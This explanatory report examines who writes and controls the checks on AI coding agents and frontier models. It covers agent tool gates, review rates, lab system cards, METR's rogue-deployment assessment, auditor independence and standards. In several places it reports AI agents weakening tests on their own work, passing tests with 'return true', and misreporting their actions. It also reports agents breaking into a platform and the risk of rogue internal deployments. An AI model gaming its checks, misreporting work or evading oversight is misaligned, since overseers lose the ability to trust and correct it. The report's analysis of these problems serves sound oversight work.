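Written procedures are more specific than survey answers. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot agent can open a pull request but cannot merge it, so someone else has to. The agent therefore doesn't decide whether its own work is accepted, but it may still write the tests.

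Anthropic's Claude Code offers two checks that run earlier, when the agent tries to finish. In the first, the user states a goal and a separate evaluator model decides whether the agent has reached it. If the evaluator decides it has not, the agent keeps working, so the agent's own claim to have finished is not enough. But if the evaluator reads only the conversation, a confident false report may mislead it, as such reports misled Advani's judges.

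The second check is a script that runs when the agent tries to stop and can block it from stopping. A team could have the script run the project's tests, for example. Unlike a model's judgment, the script's result doesn't depend on how confident the agent's summary sounds. However, some of the agents in Transluce's records weakened checks on their own work, so the script and the tests need to be kept where the agent can't edit them, as StrongDM's scenarios are.

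Each time the script blocks the agent from stopping, the agent also gets another attempt and another chance of a false pass, so a record of how often this happened would help the reviewer.

### A gate that another team owns

The shopping-rewards company Fetch describes in *Eval Gate Operations* how it divides responsibility for the agents it builds itself. A platform team supplies LLM judges and a gate to several product teams, which Fetch calls "verticals".

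| Part of the gate | Owner |
|---|---|
| Rules for the LLM judges | Platform team |
| Conventions for pass marks | Platform team |
| Software that retrieves the judges and runs the gate | Platform team |
| The agent's evaluation project and the records in it | Product team |
| Choice of which judges apply to which category of work | Product team |

A product team first copies the judge templates it needs into its own project, then declares which judges apply to each category of work. To roll out a new version, the team calls the gate with a milestone, a sample of the agent's work and a list of judges, and the software compares the judges' scores with the pass marks. The platform's software can read the team's records but cannot change them.

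This stops the people who want to ship from setting the judges' wording or the pass marks, which is more separation than most of Pan and colleagues' interviewees describe. The last row of the table still leaves a gap. An invoicing team could not soften the judge that checks dates, but it could leave that judge off the list or supply a sample with no invoices from around midnight. Other people at Fetch see the choice of judges in ordinary code review, but the explicit requirement for a platform-team review applies to changes to a judge template that several product teams share, not to that choice.

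Pass marks can also move for legitimate reasons, such as when someone rewrites a judge's instructions and the scores shift. Fetch then requires whoever made the change to tick a box confirming that the pass marks have new baselines or that someone has filed a task to set them. Fetch says it uses a checkbox because no simple program can tell a harmless rewording from a change that moves every score. If the team sets the new mark at the current agent's score, that agent will automatically pass.

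After release, if a safety judge's score falls below its minimum, Fetch plans to cut the agent's share of traffic to zero automatically and alert the engineer on call. The automatic cut depends on a component that was unfinished when Fetch wrote the guide, so an operator makes the cut by hand until the component is ready. A fall in quality leads to an alert and an investigation within 24 hours. The guide gives no figures on how many bad releases the gate has stopped.

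### Changes and staged releases

A pass also applies only to the configuration of the agent that was tested. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break workflows that had worked with older ones, so some teams kept the old models running. It makes sense to repeat the evaluation whenever the model, instructions or tools change. But if the same team keeps choosing both the changes and the test tasks, it will gradually fit the agent to those tasks.

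Staged release tests an agent on real requests, which nobody on the team wrote. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of these requests while users still get the old version's answers. Next, the new version may serve a small share of real users, which operators increase if nothing goes wrong. Many of Pan and colleagues' interviewees also started with their own employees, where errors did less harm and experts could catch them.

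A shadow run would probably have caught the invoice error if it compared the new export with the Berlin firm's existing bookkeeping. The monthly totals would have differed, and someone would have asked why. A limited-traffic release is less likely to catch it. The file opens, the customer sees plausible figures, and the accountant may not notice the missing invoice until she closes the month, when the export could already have reached every customer.

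| Gate | Who writes the criterion | Who can change it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's pull request | The project's people, plus any tests the agent adds | Administrators set the rules; the agent can propose changes to tests | Someone other than the agent merges |
| Claude Code's goal | The user | The user | A separate evaluator model |
| Claude Code's stop script | The user or team | Anyone with permission to edit it, which may include the agent | The script |
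| Fetch's gate | Platform team writes the judges; product team selects them | Each team for its own part, through review | Software compares scores with pass marks |
| Shadow run or limited traffic | The team in charge of the release | The same team | Operators, or a rule they have set |

### Human review when output doubles

Most of these gates still need a person to read something. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how that reading changed at a medium-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

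Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. This increase includes the effects of changes at the company other than AI use. The main estimate by He and colleagues of the increase associated with AI use is lower, at 1.46 times. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

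The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table combines the shares with the growth in volume to show how the amount of review changed. Its figures are approximate and scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025.

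| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

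### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These results could mean that the company doubled its output without losing quality, or that reviewers stopped finding the faults.

The merge rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because it depends on both the quality of the work and the strictness of the review. If 90% of changes are sound and reviewers merge all of those plus a tenth of the faulty ones, the merge rate is 91%. If only 80% are sound and hurried reviewers merge all of those plus half of the faulty ones, the merge rate is 90%, but the share of merged changes that are faulty rises from about 1% to 11%. He and colleagues make the same point without numbers, arguing that review is no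 longer the same check once it becomes lenient or automated.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. They did not become more common, as they should have if thinner review had let through many changes that visibly broke things. He and colleagues also found that developers did not open more bug fixes, relative to new features, in the same repository in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change. Nor were reviewers simply approving AI-written work without scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

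Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times at the April 2026 level of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Agents may have helped to clear a backlog of old bugs, or developers may have been repairing new ones. The company's records could not separate the two. The check on later fixes misses repairs made by a colleague or after the second week, and a team with a fast agent may patch a fault rather than revert the change.

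Someone also has to notice the fault before the change is reverted. The UTC mistake would probably go unnoticed at both the 7-day and the 14-day check, because it shows up only at the end of a month and only to someone who knows the books.

He and colleagues conclude that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out some harm. That seems right, and the result is useful because a collapse was a real possibility with AI writing 90% of pull requests. The company could learn more by drawing a random sample of changes that merged without a human comment and having experienced engineers review them properly, without telling them how each had been approved. This would estimate the share of changes the engineers would have rejected, which the merge rate does not show.

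### Which changes go unread

The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending on the tools. Studies of other repositories agree that review is under pressure, but disagree about how much review has been lost.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and this rate stayed level over time. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of the difference comes from people who already worked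 without much review.

Across open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI are closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents it covers draw more comments. These findings conflict partly because the researchers count differently. A few large projects can dominate a total, so *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each project first. It finds that the median project merges almost no pull requests without review, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

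Projects that merge some changes unreviewed skipped review for 25% of agents' bug fixes, 41% of their refactorings (changes to code's structure that should not affect its behaviour) and 69% of their changes to tests. For human contributors, the rates ranged from 8% to 14%. The paper suggests that projects choose what to review by perceived risk, and a new test looks harmless because it cannot break the product by itself. But the next agent's work will have to pass that test, so if nobody reads it, a mistaken expectation such as the UTC month becomes part of the standard for accepting later changes.

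## When an agent's developer writes the tests for its release

A bad test that nobody reads can let a faulty change into one company's software, but if an AI laboratory tests a new agent badly, a faulty agent can reach thousands of companies. Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI set their own conditions for release, write most of the tests, run them, interpret the results and decide whether to release the agent. This is self-certification in the second meaning of "the same party".

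### From threshold to release

An AI company starts by writing thresholds. Each describes a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a new biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework. Employees test each new model and judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Senior managers then decide whether to release it, and the company publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the employees' conclusions.

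*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), outlines how Anthropic tested one model before release. One team tested for specific capabilities, an internal stress-testing team criticised its findings, and the result went to the company's responsible scaling officer. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the final decision. The stress-testing team is a real second check because it did not do the original work, but it isn't independent verification, since both teams answer to the same chief executive.

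Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could no longer use its usual methods to rule out that its model had reached the next threshold for autonomous research, and relied on a survey of its employees instead. He made a similar complaint about a later model in *Claude Opus 5*, writing that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated". Models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, so somebody has to use judgement. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

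The company can also change the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a model used to meet Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help people who wanted to make them. Under the new version, it must be able to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", which is harder. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

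A developer can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, since the first version may have been vague or described the wrong danger. Fetch's pass marks also have to change when someone rewords a judge. But if the threshold changes as models approach it, a verdict of "not crossed" may be due more to the new wording than to the new model, so readers need to see the result under both versions.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

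Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The table lists the main risk verdicts from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model alongside what METR examined before the release.

| Risk | Anthropic's verdict | Anthropic's evidence | METR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help make existing kinds of weapon, but not novel ones | Its own evaluations and a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1 | Outside its scope |
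| Faster AI research | Far from replacing research staff; no sustained doubling of the pace of development | Internal measures | Five tasks over ten business days |
| Misalignment, when a model acts against its developers' intentions | Risk of catastrophic harm is "low" | Its August risk report | Not assessed |
| Cyberattacks | No sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | Its internal tests | Outside its scope |

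Anthropic's weapons verdict on Opus 5.5 depends heavily on its earlier verdict on Mythos 5.1. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold for novel weapons. Using what it already knows about a similar model is reasonable, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 as well.

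Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its own determination about AI research. That testing does not confirm that the model is below the company's threshold, because METR (2026) instead asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. One of METR's five tasks was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment.

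METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the outside testing look broader than it was. It names two external evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, and in the next sentence calls Opus 5.5 Anthropic's strongest model so far on an automated behavioural audit. That audit is Anthropic's own, and METR had no part in the verdict on alignment.

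The card does include unfavourable results. It reports that, without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests, and that it got worse at handling conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's overall verdicts can also become less favourable. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of its most capable general-access model as "very low". By September, after incidents involving Anthropic's models, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had changed this to "low". The change suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to reassure people, though neither rating comes with a number that an outsider could check.

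### Tests that stop a release

OpenAI's own tests delayed one model and stopped another within two months. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It later decided that Astra had reached the critical threshold, meaning that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

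OpenAI had planned to launch the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, or for how it tells users what work it has done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI therefore held the model back partly because it misreported its own work, the fault that Smyth and colleagues measured in released models.

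NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. An agent that gives up less often may have more chances to overstep. A release test that measured only completed tasks could have passed the model because it was persistent.

OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is good evidence that a developer won't always find a way to pass its own product, because the timing was very bad commercially. The launch was weeks away, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

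It is much weaker evidence of how many bad models the tests would miss. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. OpenAI's incentives were also unusual that month. Its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and the company had just halted some training. Another incident would have been expensive, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to be cautious. Self-testing is harder to trust when a model's fault is subtle and nobody is paying attention to its release.

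### One model and two scores

A developer can run a fair test and report the result accurately, but still influence that result through the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which appear here.

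| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With these features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without them.

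OpenAI had argued for such a set-up before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said that the official harness understated the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. The company had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is reasonable, because someone who buys a model with these features wants to know how it performs with them. Comparing models from different companies still requires the same conditions for each. ARC Prize now reports both results.

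Score comparisons can mislead when they omit the harness used for each score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score and enough to show that Astra was much better.

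A danger threshold reverses the developer's incentive. The developer wants the set-up that brings out the model's full ability on a benchmark that customers read, but on a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a weak set-up keeps the score down and makes release easier. If a company set its threshold at 80% on a test with these two results, its choice of harness would decide whether the model had crossed it. The people who run a danger test therefore have to show that they tried hard to get a high score, even though they work for the developer and hope for a low one.

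It also matters who does the rating. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is largely true, but outsiders can't easily check that evidence.

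A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings alone, but the percentages themselves are less certain. If Claude tends to credit a Claude agent for work that a person steered, the error affects every month's figure, and a second Claude rater would probably repeat it. A change of rating model between February and August would also affect the trend. Experienced researchers could roughly estimate the error by rating a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts.

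### Why laboratories write their own tests

Developers have a serious case for writing the tests themselves, mainly because of what they know. Anthropic's staff, for example, know how they trained a model and where earlier ones went wrong. For Opus 5.5, they added alignment tests based on real incidents, longer tasks and impossible tasks. An outsider who had never seen the incident records would have had trouble writing the incident-based tests.

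Developers also have access that outsiders usually lack. OpenAI says it monitors full records of what Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. Such a check happens months before outsiders would normally see the model. It also covers damage an agent could do while working only for its developer, which a check at release would come too late to prevent.

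Frequent releases also leave outside evaluators little time. Anthropic published system cards for new models on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. An evaluator who needed three months would have finished after two newer models had replaced the one being tested.

Finally, a developer may withhold results that are dangerous or commercially valuable. Anthropic redacted passages of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that could help someone misuse the model or would reveal proprietary information. It made those passages available to its internal stress-testing team and to technical employees more broadly, and planned to share them with some external reviewers.

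These are good reasons for developers to write tests, but weaker reasons for nobody else to write them. The company decides how much access outsiders get and how long before the launch they get it, so it is partly responsible if they lack access or time. Secrecy rules out full publication, but a few vetted reviewers can read a confidential report, as Anthropic assumed in its own plan. Only the argument from knowledge would still hold if policy changed, and it is a stronger reason to let employees suggest tests than to let them decide what counts as a pass.

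### METR's look inside four companies

METR has tried to find out how much an outsider can learn with better access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

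METR asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

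METR examined each of the four companies as a whole and did not need any of them to be releasing a model. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, and its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one covering August to October 2026.

The companies also had no right to approve the public report, unlike OpenAI in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR is nevertheless candid about the limits of its independence:

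- Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers can't know whether a fifth one took part and withdrew.
- The companies could redact unpublished information, and METR flagged this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

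METR says its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and the credits to run them. A laboratory that dislikes an assessment can decline the next one and lose little, while METR would lose much of what it needs to do its job. This dependence puts pressure on METR even though it takes no payment.

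### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to obtain environmental audits from third parties, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator to test what happens when auditors stop depending on the plants they audit.

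Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Out of every 100 plants, 93 passed but only 41 were within the limit. Even if all 41 of those passed, only 44% of passes were correct. A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit, since 41% of all plants were.

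The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the sample to a new system with four changes. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Because the changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues' comparison of the two groups can't show how much each change contributed.

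### What carries over to AI

The auditors under the old system were already outsiders, and most of the passes they gave were wrong. Hiring an outside evaluator is therefore not enough if the developer chooses the evaluator, controls its income or access, and can replace it. This is the firmest lesson for AI because it depends on the relationship between the evaluator and the party being evaluated, and very little on what is being audited.

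Repeat measurements would work well for some AI tests. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the tests in a system card with the same model and settings. ARC Prize already does something similar when it runs a company's model itself. Assigning evaluators at random is harder, because it requires a pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had many firms that could measure particulates, but few organisations can judge whether a model could speed up AI research.

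The larger difference is in what the evaluator measures. A plant's emissions can be measured and compared with a legal limit, so a second technician can show that the first one was wrong. No instrument measures whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Honest evaluators may disagree about it, so an evaluator who disagrees with another can't prove that the other gave in to pressure.

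The trial also tested only the effect of incentives, because the auditors were able to measure the pollution correctly but had a reason not to. Paying AI evaluators differently would not fix an error they share with the laboratory, such as failing to think of a necessary test.

Finally, Gujarat's auditors worked within a regulatory system, and a plant had reason to expect consequences if its auditor truthfully reported high emissions. If an AI evaluator's report goes only to the developer, or to readers who can't act on it, more truthful reporting may not make the product safer.

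### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the developer checks the system against the Act's requirements and declares that it conforms. The Act requires an outside body to assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

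Even where the Act requires an outside body, the developer generally chooses and pays that body, as the plants in Gujarat did. The parallel isn't exact, because these bodies need official designation and have to meet independence rules.

Separate rules apply to the general-purpose models behind most agents. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

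SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify developers, who would get some protection in lawsuits in return. This would give developers a reason to seek certification, and so possibly a reason to look for an easy certifier. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that also collected reports of misconduct. That would make a bad auditor easier to identify, but it wouldn't change who hires auditors.

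The main commitments that apply across the United States are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

Earlier that month, Amodei had called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators working inside the company could see a model well before its launch, which would answer much of the objection about access and speed. METR, by contrast, had ten days of remote access to Opus 5.5. Judging by METR's account of its constraints, the value of the pledges will depend on details such as whether an evaluator can publish without the company's approval and whether the company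 can end the arrangement without telling anyone.

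## Ways to separate acceptance criteria from the system being assessed

Checks on a piece of software can be partly independent of the worker, just as an evaluator inside a laboratory may be free to publish but still depend on the company for access. At least five things can come from someone other than the worker, and separating one of them does not separate the others.

| What is separate | In the invoice example | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
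|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The accountant lists the right month for real invoices | The agent's misreading becomes the expected answer | The agent reads the list and fits the code to it |
| Information | The list is on a server the agent cannot read | The agent fits the code to the tests | The list omits an important case |
| Model | Another company's model writes the tests | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes both models make |
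| Authority | The agent cannot edit the tests or the pass mark | Someone weakens a test after it fails | A bad test stays in place |
| Pay and reporting line | The reviewer does not work for the manager who wants to launch | Pressure to approve | An honest reviewer does not know the right answer |

Only the accountant's list adds information about how the Berlin firm keeps its books. Locking the agent's UTC tests against edits would preserve the mistake.

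### How older fields define independence

IEEE 1012 is an engineering standard for verification and validation, which means checking that a product meets its requirements and serves its users' needs. IEEE (2025) published the current edition, and IEEE (2012) devoted an annex of an earlier one to independent verification. The standard distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical: the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem.
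- Managerial: the checkers choose what to examine and report their findings without the developers' permission.
- Financial: the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, guidance from Malaysia's government digital agency, requires all three at every stage, from requirements to maintenance. Starting at the requirements matters because a checker who arrives after the code is finished has to work with whatever definition of "month" is already in the documents. The US National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent verification just when large changes make it most necessary.

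DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, requires more checks by someone other than an item's developer as the consequences of failure get worse. An automated tool can sometimes take that person's place. The standard also requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements, then measure which code those tests ran to find gaps. A team that lets an agent read its own code and write tests for it roughly reverses this process.

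ISO/IEC 17000, which defines the vocabulary of product certification, classifies checks by the checker's interest in the product. A first-party assessment is done by the supplier, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. A laboratory's system card is therefore a first-party assessment, and the Berlin accountant's check is a second-party one. Second parties get less attention than third parties, but the accountant knows what the export is for and loses something if it is wrong.

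American banks must control the risk from their models, such as formulas that predict which borrowers will default. From 2011, the main guidance was a letter called SR 11-7, which said that validation should generally be done by people who neither developed nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced that letter on 17 April and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

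SR 26-2, the new guidance on model risk management, does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and that they plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including agents. A bank therefore can't cite SR 26-2 as the standard its coding agent has met.

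These older definitions were mostly written for people, and they assume that a different person brings different knowledge. Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed that this is only partly true even of people. A fresh copy of a model meets the literal definition of technical independence because it took no part in the development, but its understanding of the problem comes from the same training as the original's.

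### What an outside verdict adds

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured something close to how many more faults a team finds when the tests are independent of the coding agent. They took 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects and turned each into a chain of 20 requests. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, building on the code it had left behind. After each request, tests written by the projects' own developers, which the agent never saw, checked the result.

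On average, ten models completed 51% of the chains, meaning that the final code passed every hidden test. Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains, but after each failed request they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one attempt at a repair. Completion rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models, and for seven of the ten the confidence interval excluded zero. With repairs, the share of chains in which a working feature broke also rose by 3 to 9 points.

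Catching mistakes early seems to matter more than who wrote the code. When the existing code had passed the hidden tests, agents did about 1 point worse on average starting from their own code than from the developers' code. When the existing code contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Some of those requests were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when agents started from the developers' code.

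More informative verdicts helped more. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without explanation. Rare false alarms did little harm. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct results lowered completion by at most 2 points.

The experiment shows the value of a nearly ideal checker, which already has the right answers and examines every step. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that nobody who deploys an agent has their hidden grader, and that few people will write a test for every request. They advise users to try each feature before asking for another that depends on it.

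### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM tried to build such a checker without anyone reading code. McCarthy, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan founded its AI team in July 2025 and decided that people would not write code either. They made little progress at first, and adding tests helped only until the agents started passing them with `return true`.

The team then switched to user scenarios, often stored outside the codebase. It now measures "satisfaction", the share of observed runs through all the scenarios that probably satisfied the user, instead of whether every test passed. A language model helps judge the runs.

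StrongDM's software manages who may use services such as Slack and Google Drive, so testing it means using those services. The real services limit requests, charge for them and may mistake a test for an attack, so the team had agents build working copies of six: Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy calls these copies the Digital Twin Universe and writes that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

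According to Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, an agent built each copy from the service's public documentation. To keep the copies faithful, Taylor aimed for full compatibility with the popular public client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the service.

StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the resulting code to the weights of a machine-learning model, whose correctness people infer only from outward behaviour. This comparison is risky for security software because scenarios won't reveal a forgotten back door unless one of them triggers it.

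An average satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. Suppose there are 50 scenarios with 20 runs each, and 49 of the scenarios satisfy the user every time. In the last one, a dismissed employee should lose access but keeps it in all 20 runs. Average satisfaction is still 98%, so a team would need to set separate pass marks for scenarios like that one.

Stanford Law School objects that it is circular for the same kind of model to write code and judge it. A test is useful because the person who writes it has different assumptions and oversights from the person who wrote the code. Using the same kind of model for both tasks shrinks this difference, and more varied tests can't fully restore it.

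The objection applies to the copied services too. If an agent misreads Okta's documentation while building the copy and makes the same mistake while building the product, the product will work with the copy but fail with the real Okta. The client libraries are written for the real service, so they would expose many such errors, but only in the functions they use. People also curate the scenarios, so not every assumption comes from a model. The circularity is therefore partial, and it is strongest in the judging.

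A supplier could truthfully tell a buyer that agents wrote the software and that its satisfaction score exceeded a threshold. But according to Stanford Law School, no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and no procurement checklist covers whether the building and testing agents share blind spots. The school also says that the contracts still disclaim liability in the language companies used when people wrote and reviewed every line.

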